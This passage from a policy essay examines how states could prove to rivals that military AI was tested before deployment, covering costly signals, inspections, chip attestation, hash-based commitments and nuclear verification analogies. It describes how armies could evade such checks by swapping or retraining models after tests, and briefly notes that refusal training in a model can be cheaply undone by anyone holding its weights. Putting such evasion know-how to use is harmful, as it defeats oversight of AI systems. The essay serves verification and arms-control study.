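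The case for sharing is much stronger when a rival's mistake could start a war. Neither side gains if the other's warning software mistakes a flock of birds for a missile, or if a faulty drone crosses the border during a crisis. A state should want its rival's software to be well tested in these cases, even if the rival learns something it can use elsewhere.

Much also depends on what the two sides share. The advice to test in snow is helpful, but most competent engineers would think of it. A library of 3,000 labelled images of carriers in snow would save a rival months of work, and a list of the spotter's known faults would show the rival how to hide its own vehicles. The 22 practices are all closer to the general advice than to the images or the list of faults. They would help an inexperienced army more than an advanced one, which is a reason to take some care in publishing detailed methods,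 but not much of a reason for Washington and Beijing to keep general principles from each other. In the race model described earlier, the danger also comes mainly from revealing capabilities, which a test manual can leave out.

Governments can also use shared standards to appear more careful than they are. A government could endorse every declaration, publish an excellent manual and then waive the tests whenever they took too long. Its endorsement might help it resist a binding treaty, since it could claim that responsible states already follow good practice. The vague wording of the existing texts makes this easy. If a government instead promised to publish its test manual by 1 June and announce any later change, other states could at least notice if it broke that promise.

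The harm from such a deception depends on how other states respond to it. An army that tests its air defences to protect its own pilots loses nothing if a rival only pretends to do the same. But an army that holds back a useful weapon for six months because a rival has promised to do the same could lose the war if the promise is false. A state would be unwise to accept such a bargain based on a published manual.

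## Proving to a rival that the tests were done

In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should always take part in military decisions, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A promise to test military AI before using it has the same weakness. A rival can't see the trials or the software, and a drone that went through 3,000 trials looks the same as one that went through none. A government could therefore gain goodwill from the promise without doing the tests.

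Loose wording makes such promises even easier to make. In the White House accord, the companies wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt certain controls. A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investment, argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that a government lawyer would strike both words because nobody can prove such a statement false. A rival could at least try to check a sentence like "We will not field any version of the vehicle spotter that proposed a wrong target in its 3,000 trials".

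### Promises that cost something

Political scientists call a statement or action a costly signal if a bluffer would lose something by using it. Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. Leaders tie their hands when they make a public commitment and will face anger at home if they break it. They sink costs when they pay up front, for example by mobilising troops. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI. It counts a public commitment to test models as tying hands, and building test facilities as a sunk cost.

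A little arithmetic shows which of these should impress a rival. Suppose a ministry gains B if the rival believes it, and saves S by skipping the tests. If it spends c on a test range to look careful, an honest ministry ends up with B − c and a bluffer with B + S − c. The bluffer always does better, so whenever the honest ministry is willing to pay, the bluffer is too. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, make a similar argument about a country that might gain overwhelming power from AI. (A test range is slightly better evidence than this suggests, because a ministry that already owns one saves less by not using it.)

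Now suppose that outsiders catch a bluffer with probability d, and that being caught costs it L. Bluffing stops paying when

d × L > S

If S is 10 and outsiders catch half of all bluffers, a penalty of just over 20 is enough. If they catch one in 20, the penalty has to exceed 200, and if they catch nobody, no penalty is large enough. A public promise to test therefore constrains a government only if somebody can find out that it broke the promise.

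The penalty for breaking a promise may also be small. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking one made to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it, though they cite a survey experiment in which the prospect of such punishment did make assurances credible. A promise may also not outlast the government that made it. Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing office with one memo, so a Chinese planner would be right to discount any American promise that a memo can undo.

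A country's openness at home can help rivals judge whether it is bluffing. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, recall that in 1991 and 1992 the United States and Russia each promised, without inspections, to take nuclear weapons off their surface ships. Outsiders can still be certain that the United States kept its word, because its military planning and purchasing are open enough to check. They are less sure about Russia, although it probably did the same. By this logic, DOT&E's public reports are evidence for Beijing as well as for American voters, because a government that faked them would have to fool its own legislators and auditors. When the reports disappeared from the office's website, the United States became less able to convince anyone abroad that it had done the tests.

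### Four claims in one promise

The UN's Scientific Advisory Board includes "whether safety testing has been properly conducted" among the things that AI verification should establish, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. For a military system, a rival would need to believe four separate claims:

- A test took place.
- The test was adequate.
- The version in the field is the version that the army tested.
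- A bad result stopped deployment.

Proof of the first two claims is worth little alone, because an army could run 3,000 excellent trials on a version of the software it never uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), points out that a cheat will target whichever part of a scheme is easiest to get around. If a rival would detect a faked test nine times in ten but a swapped version only one time in ten, the cheat will test honestly and swap the software afterwards.

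| Measure | A test took place | It was adequate | Fielded version is the tested one | Bad result stopped deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observers at trials | Yes, for trials they attend | Partly | No | No |
| Neutral testing body | Yes | Yes, if it picks the scenes | Only if it can check drones in service | Only if it can check drones in service |
| Managed access by inspectors | Partly, from records | Partly, from the plan | For the drones they check, on that day | Partly, by searching for failed versions |
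| Secure-hardware attestation | Yes, if both sides trust the chip | No | Yes, if every drone carries such a chip | Only if the chip refuses failed versions |
| Cryptographic commitment | Not alone | Not alone | Only with inspection | Only with inspection |

### Watching, testing and inspecting

Inviting observers is the simplest of these measures. France let foreign observers watch it dismantle its plants for making nuclear weapons material, and Patton and Podvig think the visits gave sufficient assurance. That worked partly because rebuilding such a plant would take years. By contrast, observers at a drone trial see only how the drone behaves that day, in conditions the host chose. In January 2019, Russia displayed a disputed missile to foreign military attachés, but American officials had already said that observers couldn't determine its range, the point in dispute, by looking at it. Observers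 can learn even less about a drone's software by looking at the drone.

A neutral testing body could better ensure that the tests were adequate, because it could write its own and keep the test scenes hidden from both armies. No such body exists for military AI, and the national institutions it might be built on are weak or missing. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the annual budget of the main US federal agency for testing AI at $15 million, and that of its British counterpart at almost $90 million. They add that China has no specialised central equivalent. Chinese regulators can inspect a company's training data and algorithms, but The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* reports that current rules give independent evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory. A body that held both sides'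 targeting models would also be very attractive to spies.

Under managed access, inspectors see agreed places and records while their hosts hide the rest. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that inspections of, for instance, data centres can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. But states have rarely agreed to much inspection. *Proving the Negative*, an essay in War on the Rocks, recalls that in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each inspection was also a chance to spy. The treaty that both countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

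*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that verification is difficult because monitoring has to catch cheats quickly without exposing so many secrets that states refuse it. According to the paper, only two major arms-control agreements made outside the nuclear field since the Second World War have verification requirements.

### What researchers have built so far

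Some processors contain a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that encrypts whatever runs inside it. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a statement of which program it ran, and anyone can check the signature. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype in which an auditor loads a test and a company loads its model into such an area. The chip runs the test and signs the score for a public registry, while the test questions and the model stay secret. The prototype worked for typical benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta.

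The prototype addresses the first claim well. It cannot show that the test was a good one, because an easy benchmark would produce an equally valid signature. It also depends on trust in the chip. Chinese officials may suspect a back door if an American company made the chip. And if the chip is in an American drone, the US Army has physical access to it and the laboratories needed to open it.

Attestation could in principle also cover the other two claims. Baker and colleagues describe hardware that can run only what the rules allow. A drone with such a chip might run only versions of the spotter that a neutral tester had signed. But few armies would go to war with a weapon that stops working if a foreign body withholds a signature, and the Trump administration won't let even its own suppliers have an off switch.

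Baker and colleagues give the fullest picture of what else might work. They propose six layers of verification, each meant to be able to detect cheating without the others:

- security features inside AI chips;
- devices that tap the data passing between chips;
- sensors, such as power meters, that show how hard chips are working;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence gathering.

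They outline a plausible answer to every problem they identify, but concede that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". Until that happens, a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers. The other layers could start sooner, although nobody knows how well they would work. A whistleblower programme for a secret targeting unit would also need a treaty and new laws, because it is currently a serious crime for a soldier to tell a rival about skipped tests.

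Most such proposals concentrate on hardware because software spreads easily and is hard to monitor, as *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains. The RAND scheme covers work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, which would include training the frontier models behind a planning assistant. The vehicle spotter, however, could be small enough to train on a few machines. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. The verification research is therefore furthest along for the models that companies train in huge data centres, and it offers much less for checking the software inside a drone.

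### A sealed envelope for the test plan

Cryptography offers a cheaper way to start, and a ministry can use it without anyone's consent. A hash is the digital fingerprint described earlier, often 256 bits long. Nobody can work back from a well-made hash to the original file, or find a second file with the same hash. Publishing a hash therefore commits the ministry to a file's contents without revealing them. Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed such a scheme in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* so that North Korea could commit to a full list of its nuclear sites without giving the United States a list of targets.

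Suppose a ministry adapts the scheme to the vehicle spotter. It owns 10,000 labelled scenes and wants to keep them secret.

1. On 1 March the ministry writes its test plan. The plan sets 3,000 trials, a pass mark of no wrong targets, and a rule that a version that fails stays out of service. It also lists a hash for each of the 10,000 scenes. The ministry adds a long secret random number to the file and publishes the hash of the whole.
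2. On 2 March it publishes the hash of the model, also mixed with a secret number.
3. On 3 March a public lottery produces numbers that, by a rule in the plan, pick 3,000 of the scenes.
4. The testers run the trials. On 1 April the ministry publishes one hash that covers all 3,000 results.
5. In June an inspector from the rival state arrives. The ministry hands over the plan with its secret number, and the inspector calculates the hash and compares it with the one from 1 March. The inspector then asks to see some of the results, and compares the model on a drone with the hash from 2 March.

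Without the secret numbers, if a file could contain only "pass" or "fail", a rival could hash both words and see which one matched. The lottery keeps the ministry from picking easy scenes once it knows the model's weak spots. Patton and Podvig suggest using the EuroMillions draw, or a service at the University of Chile that makes random numbers partly from earthquake readings and data on Santiago's public transport.

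To be able to reveal one result without the others, the testers hash each result with its own secret number, then keep hashing the hashes in pairs until one remains. With 3,000 results this takes 12 rounds. If the inspector asks for result 412, the ministry shows that record, its secret number and 12 other hashes, and the inspector repeats the calculation to check whether it gives the hash from 1 April. The other 2,999 results stay secret.

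If everything matches, the inspector knows that the ministry had this plan by 1 March and hasn't lowered the pass mark since. The inspector also knows that the ministry had finalized its results by 1 April, and that the drone carries the model the ministry chose before the lottery.

A hash would reveal any later change to the records, but the ministry could have invented the results before hashing them. If 5% of the records are false and each false one is recognisable, an inspector who opens 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the ministry hid a single failure, the chance is only 2%, and with this pass mark a single failure is enough to keep the spotter out of service. The inspector could largely solve this by rerunning all 3,000 laboratory trials on the hashed model, which takes a computer one night, but nobody can rerun the trials with analysts in the same way.

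A ministry could also run many test campaigns and open only the best. A spotter that is wrong once in 1,000 proposals will pass 3,000 trials about 5% of the time, so there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 campaigns would pass. Philippe and colleagues' remedy is to include in each signed commitment the hash of the one before. The ministry then cannot quietly drop a failed campaign from the chain, and the inspector can ask about every one.

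The scheme is weakest at showing that the tests were adequate. The inspector may open the plan in June and find that none of the 10,000 scenes contained snow, or that the ministry had trained the model on all of them. The rival could contribute some sealed scenes of its own, but doing so would reveal which conditions it considers difficult. On the fourth claim, the chain preserves a bad result, but only someone who can look inside the drones can tell whether the army used that version anyway.

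### Warheads and software

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, since they need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how to build one. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science*, past negotiations mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles, bombers and submarines instead, partly because checking warheads might expose secrets.

One proposed solution is an information barrier. A detector measures the object's radiation, and an electronic device withholds the measurements and shows only a result, such as a green or red light. But according to Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, the inspector could steal the hidden data, or the owner could rig the device so that a harmless object passes for a warhead.

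*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* proposes a way to verify a warhead without ever measuring the secret. Suppose an owner claims that two cups hold the same number of marbles but won't reveal the number. The owner prepares two buckets, each supposedly holding 100 marbles minus that number. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If the claim is true, both buckets hold 100 and the inspector learns nothing else. If the cups differ, the owner has at most a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round, and about 3% over five. In the real procedure, the inspector uses neutrons instead of marbles to compare an object with a warhead already known to be genuine. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that researchers later made such comparisons in an experiment, using stand-ins instead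 of warheads.

The comparison itself is much easier with software, because a hash shows whether two copies of a model are identical to the last bit. An information barrier is also easy to imagine. Both sides could inspect a computer, seal it, and load the ministry's model and the rival's scenes. A green light would mean that the model picked no wrong targets. The light should cover all 3,000 scenes at once, because an inspector who could submit them one at a time would soon discover that wet nets hide carriers.

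A state could cheat after a test is over. Patton and Podvig describe how a state with 300 missile silos could prove that it keeps at least 200 empty. It would publish a hash for each empty silo, and every six months a public draw would select one for it to open in view of commercial satellites. The state would get one day's notice, which is too short to cheat because removing a missile takes hours of visible work. To keep 150 missiles loaded between demonstrations instead of the promised 100, it would have to carry out about 100 loading and unloading operations every six months, and somebody would probably notice.

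None of that protects a software test. A technician can swap the model on a drone in minutes, indoors. The army can copy another version to 1,000 drones overnight, and it may keep a copy of a failed version that it deletes in front of inspectors. Small alterations matter too. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's internal numbers can cheaply undo training that makes it refuse certain requests. An inspection therefore shows only what a drone was running when it was checked. Philippe and colleagues would let the United States demand an inspection of any suspicious site in North Korea, but swapping a model produces no suspicious activity that a satellite could detect.

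Inspectors also cannot rely on an instrument to judge the model directly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes detectors that told types of missile apart by the neutrons they emitted, but finds no comparable instrument that would reveal an AI system's harmful behaviour in advance.

An army could deliberately make the model slower to swap by storing it in memory that nobody can rewrite, so that changing it would mean opening every drone and breaking a seal. Inspectors could then check the seals, much as they check missile silos. But the army would give up quick updates, and in a war like Ukraine's it could lose the drone's whole advantage. The idea suits systems that rarely change and that frighten neighbouring countries, such as automatic guns along a border.

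### Showing care without showing strength

The race model described earlier gives armies a reason to hide how capable their systems are, but not how carefully they test them. This addresses the fear that disclosure feeds a race, but only if an army can reveal how carefully it tests its systems without revealing how capable they are.

| What the ministry reveals | What a rival learns about its care | What a rival learns about its strength |
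|---|---|---|
| Who tests, and whether they can refuse a system | A great deal | Almost nothing |
| The number and kind of trials | A great deal | A little, such as where the army expects to fight |
| Whether a version passed | Whether the threshold has any effect | Whether the army has a usable spotter |
| The failure rate | How strict the threshold is | How good the spotter is |
| The scenes, and which ones it failed | Whether the test was hard | How to beat the spotter |

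The separation works well in the first two rows. The 22 testing practices that CNAS summarised belong there. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials planned to discuss test methods in November, and those methods belong there too.

In the lower rows, a single result can give both kinds of information. "No wrong targets in 3,000 trials" is evidence of both a careful army and a good weapon. Even a purely protective result can help an enemy. If a ministry proved that its spotter almost never marks an ambulance, it would reassure hospitals in neighbouring countries, but a ruthless opponent might start moving ammunition in ambulances.

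The essay in War on the Rocks warns that even a series of bare compliance reports may reveal how fast a laboratory works, especially to an analyst with AI tools and years of stored data. The hash chain has this flaw, because a rival who sees a new model hash every month learns how often the army updates its software. The ministry could hide this by publishing a hash on the first of every month, whether or not anything had changed.

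Hashes and sealed computers let a state safely share a little more information, because an inspector can confirm that a system passed its tests without seeing the scenes or the failure rate. But somebody still has to look at the scenes to judge whether a test was hard enough, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative cautions that a scheme that works for road-traffic statistics may be impractical for state secrets. A rival may have to settle for less than proof. Patell and Guest argue that some reassurance can be enough when an adversary is already unsure of the other side's intentions, and that probably holds for testing too.

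A failed test would be the most convincing evidence. If a ministry announces that its new spotter failed and that its troops will keep using the old one, it admits a weakness that a bluffer would rather hide, but it also shows its enemy when to attack. The ministry could reduce that danger by publishing only a hash of the failed result at first, then the result itself after a corrected version has entered service.
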